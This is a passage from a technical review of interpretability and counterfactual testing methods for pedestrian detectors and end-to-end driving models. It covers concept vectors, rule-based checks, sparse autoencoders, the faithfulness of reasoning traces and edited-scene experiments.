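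For the crossing detector, the way the developer crops the images also affects what the model can describe. If each image is cropped tightly around the missed pedestrian, the model may describe coats and parked vans, but it cannot mention the road. With a wider crop that includes the ground, it could label every pedestrian as on or off a crossing, and the results would show the miss rates of 1 and 30 per cent.

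## Human concepts inside the network

Suppose a saliency map for the hypothetical crossing detector shows a bright patch around a pedestrian's shins. The network may have responded to the shape of two legs, to denim, to shoes, or to the white stripes between the feet. Any of these would produce much the same patch, because the map shows where the network responded but not what it responded to.

A concept is a property that people can name, such as "leg" or "stripes". Developers use concept methods to look for such properties in a network's activations, the numbers that its layers compute for an image. Some methods start from a concept the developer has chosen, while others first find patterns in the activations, which people then name.

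### Fitting a direction to a concept

The best-known concept test is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim and colleagues published in 2018. To test for stripes, the developer collects images with and without zebra crossings, runs the network on them, and records one layer's activations for each image as a list of numbers h. The developer then fits a linear separator, a weighted sum v·h + b that should be positive for images with stripes and negative for the rest. Moving h in the direction of the weights v makes the activations more like those of an image with stripes.

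The separator's accuracy on new images shows how well it can detect the concept from the layer's activations. The images must be new because a separator with 384 weights can almost always divide 300 images perfectly, even if their labels are random.

The next step is to measure how the output changes along the direction:

S = ∇y(h) · v

Here y is the pedestrian score as a function of the layer's activations. If S is positive, moving the activations slightly towards "stripes" raises the score. TCAV computes the share of test images for which S is positive and compares it with the share for directions fitted to random sets of images.

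High accuracy shows only that the information is present. A network may represent crossings without using them, since its early layers respond to edges of every kind. S is meant to show whether the network uses the concept, but it can be misleading if v mixes two concepts.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, one for stripes and one for legs, and the pedestrian score is twice the leg neuron's activation. Stripes then have no influence on the score. But if the developer's crossing images are full of people and the other images show empty roads, both neurons help to separate the two sets, and the fit might give v = (0.8, 0.6). The gradient is (0, 2), so S = 0 · 0.8 + 2 · 0.6 = 1.2, which wrongly implies that stripes raise the score. If the crossings were empty too, v would be (1, 0) and S would be 0.

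Comparing v with random directions doesn't catch this mistake, because the score does depend on part of v. The developer has to break the link between people and crossings in the example images. This requires images of empty crossings and of people away from crossings, but the supplier has few of the second kind.

Concepts that software can measure take less work to label than concepts such as "leg", which a person has to mark. *Words in Motion* (2024) examines transformers that forecast the movement of road users, and fits directions in their activations for speed, acceleration, direction of travel and type of road user. Moving the activations along these directions changed the forecasts, which is better evidence that the models use these concepts than accuracy alone.

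### Checking pedestrian detectors against a rule

Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, adapted concept tests to the large object detectors used in automotive vision. She built on Net2Vec, an earlier method that maps where a concept appears by fitting a separator to each position in the feature maps. Two of her four datasets were related to driving, and she had to create the concept labels for both. She looked for concepts that a detector needs, such as eyes, and also tested whether its representation stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as a person's size.

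Concept maps can also be used to check a detector against written rules. In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) tested the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person on Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1, both trained on COCO. They left the detectors unchanged and attached small models for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles, which they trained on the body points already labelled in COCO.

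For each pixel, let a be the concept models' confidence that it shows a body part, and b the detector's confidence that it belongs to a person. The value of b comes from the predicted box around the pixel and is zero if there is no box. Fuzzy logic allows a rule to be partly true. In one of the versions that Schwalbe and colleagues compared, the truth of "if body part, then person" is 1 − a + ab, so the alarm for a violation is

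1 − (1 − a + ab) = a(1 − b)

If the crossing detector draws no box around a woman beside a parked van, and the leg model gives her shins a value of 0.8, the alarm is 0.8. A box with confidence 0.9 would lower it to 0.08. But if there were no box and the leg model gave her shins only 0.1, the alarm would be 0.1 and nobody would notice that the detector had missed her. The rule can therefore reveal a miss only where an earlier layer still contains readable evidence of the person. The crossing detector could well contain such evidence if it recognises legs but needs stripes before it reports anyone.

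The rule "a visible head and legs imply a person" doesn't apply to someone whose legs are behind a car, so Schwalbe and colleagues let any one body part trigger the rule. Their version can still fail in crowds. If the detector misses a child standing in front of a detected adult, the rule doesn't flag the error because the child's legs lie inside the adult's box.

| | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet D1 |
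|---|---|---|
| Overlap of concept maps with labels (IoU), worst to best body part | 0.18–0.44 | 0.14–0.34 |
| Average truth of the rule | 0.991–0.994 | 0.975–0.988 |
| AUC for missed pixels | 0.83 | 0.84–0.85 |
| AUC for images with a large missed area | 0.62–0.63 | 0.67–0.70 |

The AUC is the probability that a faulty pixel or image gets a higher alarm value than one without a fault, so random guessing gives 0.5. The ranges cover different versions of the logic, except in the top row. The average truth value is close to 1 partly because most pixels show no body part and so satisfy the rule automatically.

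Schwalbe and colleagues conclude that a single rule can uncover a substantial share of detection errors. This is fair for pixels but overstated for whole images. They report that 27.7 per cent of the test images contained a large missed area, so flagging every image would give an F1 score of 0.43. The best alarm for Mask R-CNN reached 0.47. A strict threshold looks more useful. For EfficientDet, at least 95 per cent of the alarms could be correct if the developer accepted finding only about a tenth of the faulty images. That is too few for a warning system in a car, but enough for an engineer to study.

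When Schwalbe and colleagues looked at the images that violated the rule most, they found that EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly covered. Mask R-CNN drew boxes that were too small around people who were split into separate parts by an obstacle, and it seemed to confuse people with animals and puppets. As with clusters of failures, these patterns remain candidate causes until someone compares them with the correct detections.

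The reverse rule, that a person should have a visible body part, is meant to catch false detections. It works poorly for occluded people, since a correct box around a person would violate it if only their coat showed behind a parked car. False detections were also rare, at 1.6 per cent for Mask R-CNN and 0.03 per cent for EfficientDet. The AUC reached 0.93 and 0.99, but the best F1 scores were only 0.25 and 0.12, because with so many correct boxes, even a low rate of false alarms produces more false alarms than there are real errors. Schwalbe and colleagues also warn that rules based on typical anatomy could lead to unfair safety guarantees.

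### Tracing one channel's relevance

The concept models in these experiments show what a layer contains. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) instead measures how much one part of the layer contributed to a particular output. It runs layer-wise relevance propagation back to a chosen layer, sets the relevance of every channel except one to zero, and then continues back to the pixels. In the earlier example where the legs received a relevance of 0.9, the stripes 0.3 and the van −0.3, CRP could keep only the stripes' 0.3 and show which pixels it came from.

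In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues extended CRP to networks that draw boxes around objects or label every pixel. They treat each channel as a concept and name it by looking at the images where it was most relevant. This requires no concept labels for training, but a person still has to inspect the images.

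To test whether the relevance of a channel reflects how much the network uses it, the researchers switched off channels one by one and recorded how quickly the network's score fell. In all four networks, including one trained on Cityscapes street scenes, the score fell faster when they started with the most relevant channels rather than the most active ones. A channel can be active on objects other than the one being explained. For example, a channel for giraffe skin was active on every giraffe in a picture, although only one was in the box being explained.

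They also calculated a context score for each channel, which is the share of its positive relevance that lies outside the object. When they replaced the background with noise or plain colours, the channels with high context scores tended to change most. The correlation between context score and change was between 0.55 and 0.80, depending on the network.

Dreyer and colleagues found that channels that respond to dogs in the detector YOLOv6 also contributed to the detection of frisbees. Switching off these channels lowered the frisbee score by about 6 per cent in pictures with dogs and had little effect in other pictures. When they painted a dog out of one picture, the detector missed the frisbee, but this single case doesn't show how often a dog's presence determines whether the detector finds a frisbee.

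In the training data, 97 per cent of surfboards appeared with a person, but only 5 per cent of people appeared with a surfboard. Switching off the person channels affected the network's results for surfboards more than switching off the surfboard channels affected its results for people. Like the surfboards, the supplier's pedestrians usually appear with one other thing, since 95 per cent of them are on crossings.

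The context score might still understate the problem there, because stripes between a pedestrian's feet are inside the box and count as part of the object. A single channel can also respond to several things. One YOLOv6 channel responded to waves around boats, folds in blankets and the feathers of birds, so an engineer who named it "water" would misread its response to blankets or birds. Engineers would also have many channels to name. With the propagation rule that Dreyer and colleagues consider a good compromise, 80 per cent of the relevance was spread over 18 to 42 per cent of the channels, which would be roughly 90 to 210 channels in a layer of 512.

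### Sparse autoencoders in driving models

A sparse autoencoder is a small network used to separate concepts that share a channel. It converts a layer's activations x into a list of features z, then reconstructs x from z. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − Dz‖², where D holds one direction for each feature, while allowing only k features to be active for each input. This limit tends to make each feature specific, and people can try to name it from the inputs that activate it most.

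The name given to a sparse autoencoder feature is a guess about what the feature represents. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats the features as hypotheses to test in controlled experiments. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cautions that even if the images that activate a feature most strongly look alike, this may not show that the feature influences the output.

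In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) applied sparse autoencoders just before the scoring step of GTRS and iPad, two end-to-end models that score many possible paths and choose the best. Several features in GTRS were most active when a vehicle was ahead, and one when there were yellow markings at a left turn. A "car ahead" feature also influenced the model's prediction of whether a path would obey traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that the model learned this because cars often stop close together at lights, which would make the car a spurious cue. In iPad, removing the rear camera's image did not change the features, and a developer can act on that result without naming any of them.

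Setting three GTRS features to zero raised the overall driving score from 0.496 to 0.593, compared with 0.524 for the original model without an autoencoder. The share of paths that stayed within the drivable area rose from 0.75 to 0.88, but the progress score fell from 0.64 to 0.54, so the model drove more cautiously.

The experiment shows that changing this layer changes the driving, but not that a bad concept caused the bad driving, because Motzkus and Bernhard do not identify a human concept for any of the three features. They chose one for its negative influence on several scores and the other two because they were correlated with it. They also do not report the effect of setting three other features to zero. That comparison matters because a larger autoencoder raised the score to 0.552 with nothing set to zero, just by reconstructing the activations imperfectly.

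Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, examined a planner they had built using a single front camera and recordings from Waymo. Groups of features matched the intended route (left, right or straight on) with 98.3 per cent accuracy. The planner receives the route as an input, which makes this result less surprising. The intended route, the car's past motion and the combination of the two accounted for 67 per cent of the variation in the features, and the image alone for 14.3 per cent. Interactions between the image and the other inputs accounted for a further 18.5 per cent, so the features also depend on the camera image.

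Gagvani and colleagues used an image-editing model to turn green lights red or add stop signs and pedestrians, keeping all other inputs the same, to find out which features respond to these changes. In one scene, a red light changed the planned path from driving on to a full stop and strongly shifted the values of a few features. The researchers also raised the values of individual features and measured the effect on planned braking. Raising one of them increased planned braking in every scene tested.

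If a feature represents "reason to stop", it should respond to the edited image, and raising it should cause braking. The two effects had the expected relationship in 61 per cent of cases, compared with about half by chance. Their correlation was 0.172, so one accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in the other. Many features that respond to a red light therefore do little to stop the car. Faulty edits may explain some of the mismatch. In one picture, the editing model removed parked cars while adding a stop sign.

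The features also helped a small add-on network choose better paths, reducing the average position error by 3.44 per cent. The add-on achieved 80 per cent of that improvement with the layer's ordinary activations, so most of the benefit did not depend on separating them into features. Gagvani and colleagues compared planned paths with recorded drives and never let the planner control a car, so they could not observe what happens when changing a feature alters the next camera image.

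## Written reasons from driving models

An end-to-end driving model turns camera images and the car's recent motion directly into a trajectory, a list of positions for the next few seconds. The planners in the sparse autoencoder experiments are examples. Some end-to-end models, called vision-language-action (VLA) models, also output a reasoning trace, a written reason such as "slow down, pedestrian ahead".

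An engineer can read a trace without analysis software. But the trace is itself an output of the network, so a developer who wants to use it to explain the trajectory has to find out how the two are connected.

### Attention maps

Before driving models gave written reasons, their usual built-in explanation was an attention map. An attention layer gives each image region i a weight αᵢ and passes on the sum Σ αᵢvᵢ, where the value vᵢ is the information from that region. The map shows only the weights, so it can highlight a region that contributes nothing to the sum. For example, it would highlight sky with a weight of 0.6 and a value of 0 more strongly than a pedestrian with a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5, even though the sky contributes 0 and the pedestrian contributes 0.5.

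In 2017, Kim and Canny hid each highlighted image region in turn and kept only those whose removal changed the steering angle. A year later, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues trained a second network to describe a driving network's actions in words. That text came after the action, so it could not have influenced it. In most vision-language-action (VLA) models the text comes first, so it can influence the action but doesn't necessarily do so.

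### From images to a sentence and a path

Most of the tests below use Alpamayo R1 or its successor Alpamayo 1.5, two openly released NVIDIA models. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how they work. A vision-language model takes the images, the car's past motion and a text prompt, and generates the trace piece by piece. Another network, the action expert, then refines random numbers into a trajectory. Each of its layers can use the stored intermediate results of the matching layer in the language model.

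Those stored results cover the images and the past motion as well as the trace, so the action expert could produce a good path without using the trace. Other designs could also produce a path without relying on their written reasoning. AutoVLA generates the path as tokens after its written reasoning. ORION answers three rounds of questions about the scene, then passes a compressed planning token to the part that generates the path.

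### Training on labelled reasons

Alpamayo's language model learns from labelled traces and its action expert from recorded trajectories. For a labelled trace y and an input x, training minimises

−Σ log p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

which is small if the model assigns a high probability to each next piece of the labelled sentence. For the trajectory, the program mixes the recorded path a with random noise ε:

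z = (1 − t)ε + ta

The action expert takes z as input and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the path. Neither calculation measures whether the path matches the sentence.

The labels can also be wrong, because nobody recorded why the human driver slowed down and the labeller has to infer it from the video. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes using human and automatic labelling to link each driving decision to its causes in the scene, in a format called Chain of Causation. A labeller shown what the car did next can easily find a reason that fits. A developer can check for this by labelling the same scenes with and without the recorded path, as *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026) does with 100 scenes and one labelling model.

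*Alpamayo-R1* also describes a later stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates outputs and training favours those that score well. One score measures agreement between the trace and the trajectory. Training can raise this score by making the trajectory follow the trace, which makes the trace a cause of the trajectory, or by teaching the model to describe the trajectory it would have produced anyway.

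Training a model to drive may also make it worse at reasoning about causes. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao et al., 2026) tested 13 models on which things in a scene affect the car and what would happen if they changed. Four driving models scored 2.3 to 33.7 percentage points lower than general models built on the same language model. Alpamayo 1.5 had the largest drop, to 36.9 per cent, which is below the 45.8 per cent expected from guessing. The test counted unreadable answers as wrong, so part of the drop may come from answers that were not in the required format. Across the 13 models, accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with trajectory error (r = −0.1).

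### A correct reason that isn't the cause

Suppose the supplier of the invented crossing detector trains a VLA model on the same city drives. In nearly every scene where the car slows for someone, that person is on a zebra crossing, and the label reads "slow down for the pedestrian". The text part learns to recognise the person, while the path part learns to brake for the stripes. On the supplier's test images, the text correctly mentions the pedestrian and the model brakes when it should, but it brakes because of the stripes rather than the person.

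On a country road without crossings, the same model might output "slow down, pedestrian ahead" with a path that holds 50 km/h. An engineer could spot this mismatch. But if the text part also relied on crossing stripes, the text would be "keep speed, road is clear", which agrees with the path and is just as dangerous.

### Finding and sorting failures with traces

Such mismatches are still useful to a developer because software can search thousands of scenes for them. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) collected 150 trace-trajectory pairs from Alpamayo 1.5 in simulations built from real drives. They labelled a trace reliable if its claims about the scene were true, the manoeuvre was safe and the reason supported the manoeuvre.

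A third of the traces failed, and 43 of these 50 contained a claim that the images did not support, such as that a vehicle was ahead when it was really in the next lane. Traces were less reliable for lane changes (16 of 42) than for lane keeping (61 of 75). Yu and colleagues chose the scenes for variety, so these rates don't apply to ordinary driving, but a team can still use them to decide which scenes to collect next.

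Of the 100 reliable traces, 26 came with a trajectory that did not match the trace. Seven of those 26 trajectories were unsafe, compared with two of the other 74. If safety were unrelated to whether the trajectory matched the trace, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in a thousand.

Software has trouble finding such mismatches because a trace refers to lanes and other vehicles, while a trajectory is only a list of coordinates. In one scene, the plan in the trace was to nudge left around a bin, but the path ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's initial heading because the road curved right. Relative to the centre of the lane, the car had moved from 0.96 m right to 0.54 m left, which matched the trace. When Yu and colleagues gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 these lane positions as well as the raw coordinates, its false alarms fell from 15 to 4, and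 it found 21 of the 26 mismatches instead of 18.

An engineer who looked only at those 25 flagged scenes would see seven of the nine unsafe trajectories for a quarter of the work. However, people had already removed the 50 unreliable traces by hand, and these contained eight of the 17 unsafe trajectories in the full set. A team that runs the search on raw output will have to deal with the unreliable traces as well.

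### Lost in Fog

Without map data or a judge, a developer can still disturb the input and check whether the trace changes. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) did this with Alpamayo R1 in *Lost in Fog*. Both work for NVIDIA, which developed the model. They applied eight disturbances to camera images from 1,996 recorded driving scenes: four strengths of pixel noise, darkening, brightening, and two densities of artificial fog. They compared each disturbed run with an undisturbed run of the same scene, making 15,968 comparisons.

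A trace counted as changed if even one word differed, but 98.9 per cent of the changed traces had a different action word or object. In one example, the original trace described keeping a distance from a vehicle ahead, while the changed trace described driving on because nothing needed attention.

When the trace stayed the same, the trajectory deviated from the undisturbed one by 4.1 m on average. When the trace changed, it deviated by 21.8 m, or 5.3 times as much. These distances are easy to misread. For an undisturbed path with points pₜ and a disturbed one with points qₜ, the deviation is

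D = √( Σₜ ‖pₜ − qₜ‖² )

and the sum runs over 64 points. A constant gap of 0.63 m therefore gives a deviation of 5 m, and 21.8 m corresponds to a typical gap of about 2.7 m. The reported averages only make sense on this reading. Two paths that each lie about 2 m from the recorded drive cannot lie 10 m apart on average, which is the mean deviation over all the comparisons.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj treat any deviation above 5 m as unsafe and consider it enough to cross several lanes at highway speed. But if the gap grows steadily, a deviation of 5 m means the paths end about 1.1 m apart, which is sometimes dangerous but often harmless.

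| Disturbance | Rise in average distance from the recorded drive | Traces changed | Deviation with a changed trace, relative to an unchanged one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest noise | 0.01 m | 18.1% | 12.8 times |
| Light fog | 0.06 m | 16.9% | 13.5 times |
| Darkening | 0.05 m | 39.0% | 4.1 times |
| Heavy fog | 0.09 m | 33.8% | 4.5 times |
| Strongest noise | 0.30 m | 52.7% | 2.7 times |

Undisturbed trajectories averaged 2.00 m from the recorded drive, so the disturbed ones were often different but not much worse. One explanation is that many scenes allow more than one sensible plan, such as following a slow vehicle or passing it, and a little noise switches the model from one to the other.

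### What the correlation of 0.99 means

The best-known result from *Lost in Fog* is a correlation of 0.99 between changes in the trace and deviations of the trajectory, calculated from eight averages, one for each disturbance. Strong noise disrupts both outputs and weak noise disrupts neither, so these averages would correlate even if the trace and the trajectory never influenced each other. Across individual runs, the correlation is 0.53, so whether the trace changed accounts for 28 per cent of the variation in the deviation.

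The link holds within each type of disturbance, with correlations from 0.38 to 0.64, so the strength of the disturbance can't fully explain it. A common cause still could, since the text part and the path part may both miss a distant vehicle that disappears in the noise. Priyadershi and Frtunikj themselves call the link correlational.

The trajectory could also change for a technical reason, even if the action expert ignored the wording. The model uses random numbers both to choose its words and to set the starting noise for the trajectory. Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the random seed before each run, but if both steps draw on the same stream, a longer or shorter trace changes which numbers are left for the trajectory. Fixing the starting noise separately would rule this out.

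A changed trace is a useful warning signal, within limits. A deviation above 5 m followed in 83 per cent of cases where the trace changed, and a changed trace preceded 65 per cent of all such deviations. But a car in real fog has no clear image of the same moment for comparison, so for now this is a laboratory test. An unchanged trace doesn't prove that the car is safe, because a disturbed run with the same trace and path counts as a success even if the undisturbed model was already going to hit someone.

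Priyadershi and Frtunikj also stopped the model from generating a trace by limiting the output to a single token. Trajectory error was on average 11.8 per cent lower with the trace, so generating it may help the model to drive. However, an action expert trained with traces may simply do worse when one is missing.

### Editing the trace

Researchers can test whether a trace's wording affects the trajectory by keeping the images fixed, replacing the trace and recalculating the trajectory. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this at Uber AV Labs in the driving simulator CARLA. As a control, they first reinserted each model's own trace and confirmed that nothing changed.

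ORION had looked like the most trustworthy model because its stated intention to speed up or slow down matched its driving in 74 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the scene and the distance. Nguyen and colleagues took one of its traces that led to braking and inserted it throughout a drive on an empty road. The predicted distance after three seconds fell by an average of 0.437 m. It fell by 0.429 m when the same words were in random order, and by 0.846 m when the text was just the word "depicts" repeated. The text affects ORION's path, but its meaning doesn't seem to. ORION's stated intentions probably match its driving because both are responses to the same images.

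Alpamayo 1.5 matched its traces less often but responded to their meaning. Inserting a trace about a car ahead shortened the predicted path after two seconds by 0.391 m, and a trace about accelerating lengthened it by 0.083 m. Nguyen and colleagues then placed an obstacle in the simulated road and inserted the message that the road was clear. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three out of four, but it always stopped for a stationary car. A trace that influences the driving can therefore cause a crash when it is wrong. Alpamayo was trained on real images, and Nguyen and colleagues expect the effects to be smaller with real images because the model can make more use of what it sees.

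Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited traces on recorded drives. Any change of wording might disturb a path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

Δ = d(edited trace) − d(paraphrase)

Here d is the average distance between the new path and the original one. The table gives Δ as a percentage of the change caused by blanking the cameras.

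| Model | Trace deleted | Replaced by filler | Decision from another scene | Decision negated | Decision rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 10.1% |
| ORION | 7.4% | 8.0% | 0.9% | 4.4% | −0.7% |
| Alpamayo R1 | 6.8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 3.1% | 14.9% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 18.3% | 19.5% |

The planned path of AutoVLA and ORION depends mainly on whether a proper reasoning trace is present. Alpamayo 1.5's path depends on what the trace means, but even a contradictory decision moves it less than a fifth as much as blanking the cameras. Deleting the trace has hardly more effect than rewording it. This is probably because the images already contain the information in the trace, so a true trace is seldom needed, though a false one can still push the path off course. In one *CausalDriveBench* scene, replacing the trace left Alpamayo 1.5's path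 unchanged, which is consistent with an effect that varies from scene to scene.

Tests like these also let a developer compare model versions. Nguyen and colleagues found effects three to five times weaker in Alpamayo R1 than in 1.5, and they credit the newer model's reinforcement learning. Manalu and colleagues treat this training as the only difference between the two. But according to Nguyen and colleagues, version 1.5 also has a stronger vision-language model and more training data, so the comparison can't show which change caused the improvement.

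Simple agreement rates are harder to compare. In Manalu and colleagues' data, Alpamayo 1.5 ended up on the side it had named, left or right, in only 71 of 155 scenes, while AutoVLA did so in 187 of 202. But they judged the side by the end point of the path, and as the bin on the curved road shows, a car can nudge left and still end up far to the right. Yu and colleagues, who had lane positions, judged 74 of 100 reliable traces from Alpamayo 1.5 to be consistent with the path. Alpamayo's low figure in the first study may be due as much to bends in the road as to the model.

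Manalu and colleagues also erased the object named in a trace from the camera images and reran AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models. The new traces no longer mentioned the object, so the text does depend on the camera images, but the paths did not always change. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 had planned to nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck erased, its trace changed to nudging left for another vehicle, while its path stayed almost the same.

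## Changing the scene to test a suspected cause

An intervention is a deliberate change to one factor, with the others held fixed, to measure its effect. Erasing the stopped truck from the camera image and running Alpamayo 1.5 again was an intervention. Saliency maps, clusters of failures and written reasons can suggest a cause but can't confirm it, especially when two factors nearly always occur together in the data. A developer can change only one of those factors and see whether the output changes.

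D-RISE also changes the picture, but it blanks out whole cells, and the training images contained no streets with blank squares. If the score falls, the reason may be the blank square itself rather than the loss of what it covered. Testing a suspected cause requires a more realistic change.

### Erasing the crossing

Suppose the developer of the invented crossing detector suspects that it relies on the stripes. The test has five steps:

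1. Write down the suspected cause and the expected result before editing anything. Here, the detector should miss more people once the stripes are gone.
2. Erase the crossing from each picture and leave the person, the shadows and the light as they are.
3. Run the same detector, with the same threshold, on the original and edited pictures.
4. Compare the results scene by scene.
5. Make a control edit. With the same software, replace an equally large patch of plain road with more plain road, and run the detector again.

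The developer chooses 200 scenes with a pedestrian on a crossing. These scenes are somewhat harder than average, because the detector might find a pedestrian who is easy to see no matter how the road was changed.

| Version of the scenes | Pedestrians found | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 192 | 96.0% |
| Patch of plain road edited | 191 | 95.5% |
| Crossing erased | 180 | 90.0% |

The model detects 12 fewer pedestrians when the crossing is erased and one fewer when plain road is edited as a control. The difference is 11 pedestrians, or 5.5 percentage points.

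These totals don't show how consistent the effect is. The detector may have missed 11 people only when the crossing was removed, and no one only after the control edit. If both edits were equally harmful, a split that uneven would occur by chance about once in 1,000 tests. But the same totals could also come from 20 people missed only without the crossing and 9 others missed only after the control edit. A split like that would occur by chance about 6 times in 100, and the developer should suspect that any disturbance of the road makes this detector unstable. The fourth step therefore compares individual scenes as well as totals. Recording the confidence scores also helps, because a pedestrian whose score falls from 0.95 to 0.50 still counts as found.

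The more closely the control matches the real edit, the more useful it is. If the plain patch is two metres from the pedestrian, it can't show what happens when the software smudges the edge of a shoe. A closer control would erase the crossing and then paint it back with the same software, so that the pixels around the feet go through the same processing and only the stripes differ.

The edit accounts for 5.5 points of the 29-point gap between pedestrians on crossings and the others. This confirms that the stripes matter but leaves most of the gap unexplained. Pose, street lamps and parked vans may account for the rest. The stripes may also matter more for people who are harder to see, and the pedestrians on crossings are mostly in full view. The developer can check this by painting crossings under pedestrians who had none and comparing the result with another control edit.

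### Searching for the smallest change

This test works only for a cause that somebody already suspects. A counterfactual image can suggest new ones. A program creates the image by searching for the smallest realistic change to a picture that alters the model's decision.

Counterfactual explanations began with tables of data, such as those used in credit scoring. An early source is *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), which deals with automated decisions about people. For a picture x₀ and a different decision y, the program looks for a new picture x that minimises

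L(M(x), y) + λ · d(x₀, x)

The first term is small if the model M makes decision y for the new picture. The second is small if the new picture is close to the original, and λ sets the balance between the two terms.

If the program can change every pixel freely, it tends to find adversarial examples, which are changes that alter the decision but are too faint for people to see. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that searching for an adversarial example is formally equivalent to searching for an explanation of this kind, and that the two differ in whether the change means anything to a person. Two street scenes that look identical but lead to different decisions reveal a weakness, but an engineer can't use them to name a cause. Two groups of researchers at valeo.ai, the AI laboratory of the car supplier Valeo, therefore let the program adjust only the settings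 of an image generator, so that every image it tries looks more or less like a street.

### STEEX and the colour of the light

Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues applied this idea in *STEEX* (2022) to a classifier that predicts from one image whether a car can move forward or has to stop. The classifier was trained on BDD-OIA, a set of 20,000 driving scenes labelled with the permitted actions.

STEEX divides the picture into regions such as road, car and traffic light. An encoder then describes the appearance of each type of region with a list of numbers. A generator can rebuild the picture from the map of regions and these lists. The program adjusts the lists in 100 small steps until the classifier changes its decision, while a penalty on the squared size of the adjustments keeps them small. The map of regions stays fixed, so a traffic light can turn green but a car can't move or disappear.

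For each of the five classifiers, four of which judged portraits, more than 99.5 per cent of the new images led to the intended decision. Jacob and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for more realistic ones. On driving scenes, STEEX scored 58.8 and an earlier method scored 141.6, while another earlier method produced almost uniformly grey pictures. STEEX scored between 10 and 27 on portraits, so its driving scenes were considerably less realistic than its portraits.

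In one scene, the program turned the traffic light green and switched off the brake lights of the car ahead. To see whether the classifier needed both changes, Jacob and colleagues restricted the search to the traffic light. The decision still changed to "move forward", although a stopped car was blocking the way. In other scenes, a green or red gleam on a building was enough to change the decision.

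The success rate of 99.5 per cent is little guide to how dangerous such a weakness is, because the program searches for any change that works and may find one that no car will ever encounter. A developer who finds the coloured gleams should add them to a few hundred ordinary scenes, with a grey gleam as the control edit, and count how often the decision changes. Even when the search targets one type of region, the rest of the picture may differ slightly from the photograph because the generator doesn't rebuild it perfectly. The unadjusted reconstruction is therefore a better baseline than the photograph.

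### OCTET and the position of objects

STEEX can't test whether the distance to the car ahead matters, and when it changes the look of one car, it tends to change all of them. *OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a generator that builds each scene from 40 "blobs". Each blob has five numbers for its position, size, shape and angle, and a longer list for its appearance. In a well-trained generator, each blob corresponds to one element of the scene, though nobody labels the blobs. OCTET can move, recolour, remove or add a car.

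The distance between two scenes is the sum of the absolute differences between their blobs. With squared differences, changing ten blobs by 0.1 each would add only a tenth as much distance as changing one blob by 1, so the program would spread its edits over the whole street. With absolute differences, both changes add the same distance, which makes it easier for the program to change only a few objects.

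Before the search, OCTET adjusts the blobs until they reproduce both the photograph and the classifier's internal features for it. The reconstruction should then lead to the same decision as the photograph, which addresses the problem of an imperfect baseline.

Zemni and colleagues tested OCTET on four decisions: moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. When limited to changes of appearance, like STEEX, OCTET produced images that were more realistic than those from STEEX and closer to the originals. In one scene the classifier didn't predict stopping, although the car ahead seemed to have its brake lights on. It would have predicted stopping if that car had been closer and its lights clearer. It would also have done so if another vehicle elsewhere had shown brake lights, which Zemni and colleagues hadn't expected. They also applied OCTET to a network that marks the drivable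 part of the road. The network marked a lane behind a broken white line as drivable, but not one behind a double yellow line.

The strongest evidence for OCTET is an experiment on a classifier with a known fault. Zemni and colleagues trained a classifier for right turns so that a car on the left could also affect its decision. Twenty people saw pictures, the classifier's decisions and counterfactual images, and another twenty saw only the pictures and decisions. Both groups then predicted the classifier's decisions for new pictures and described in their own words how it worked.

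| Group | Correct predictions | Mentioned "left" |
|---|---|---|
| With counterfactual images | 70% | 13 of 20 |
| Without | 52.5% | 0 of 20 |

The counterfactual images clearly helped, and the difference in correct predictions is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0028). But seven people saw the evidence and didn't mention the fault. The comparison group was given no explanation, so the result can't show that counterfactual images work better than saliency maps.

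Neither study explains a detector that draws boxes. For the crossing detector, the developer would have to replace the first term of the formula with the confidence score of the best box around the pedestrian, and have the program push that score below the threshold. The program might then remove the stripes. It might also shrink the pedestrian or hide her behind a van, which would change the decision for a good reason, so the developer should keep the blobs that make up the pedestrian unchanged.

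### Photographs, simulators and test tracks

A team can also change the scene in a simulator or on a real road. For the crossing, it could lay removable stripes on a closed test track and film the same walk with and without them.

| | Realism | Control | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited photographs | Real street, possible traces of editing | Good for small changes, if the editor leaves the rest alone | Low per picture, plus checking by people |
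| Simulation | Artificial throughout | Almost complete, for anything the simulator can vary | High at first, then mostly computing time |
| Staged recordings | Real road, light and sensors | Light, weather and movement differ between takes | High for every scene |

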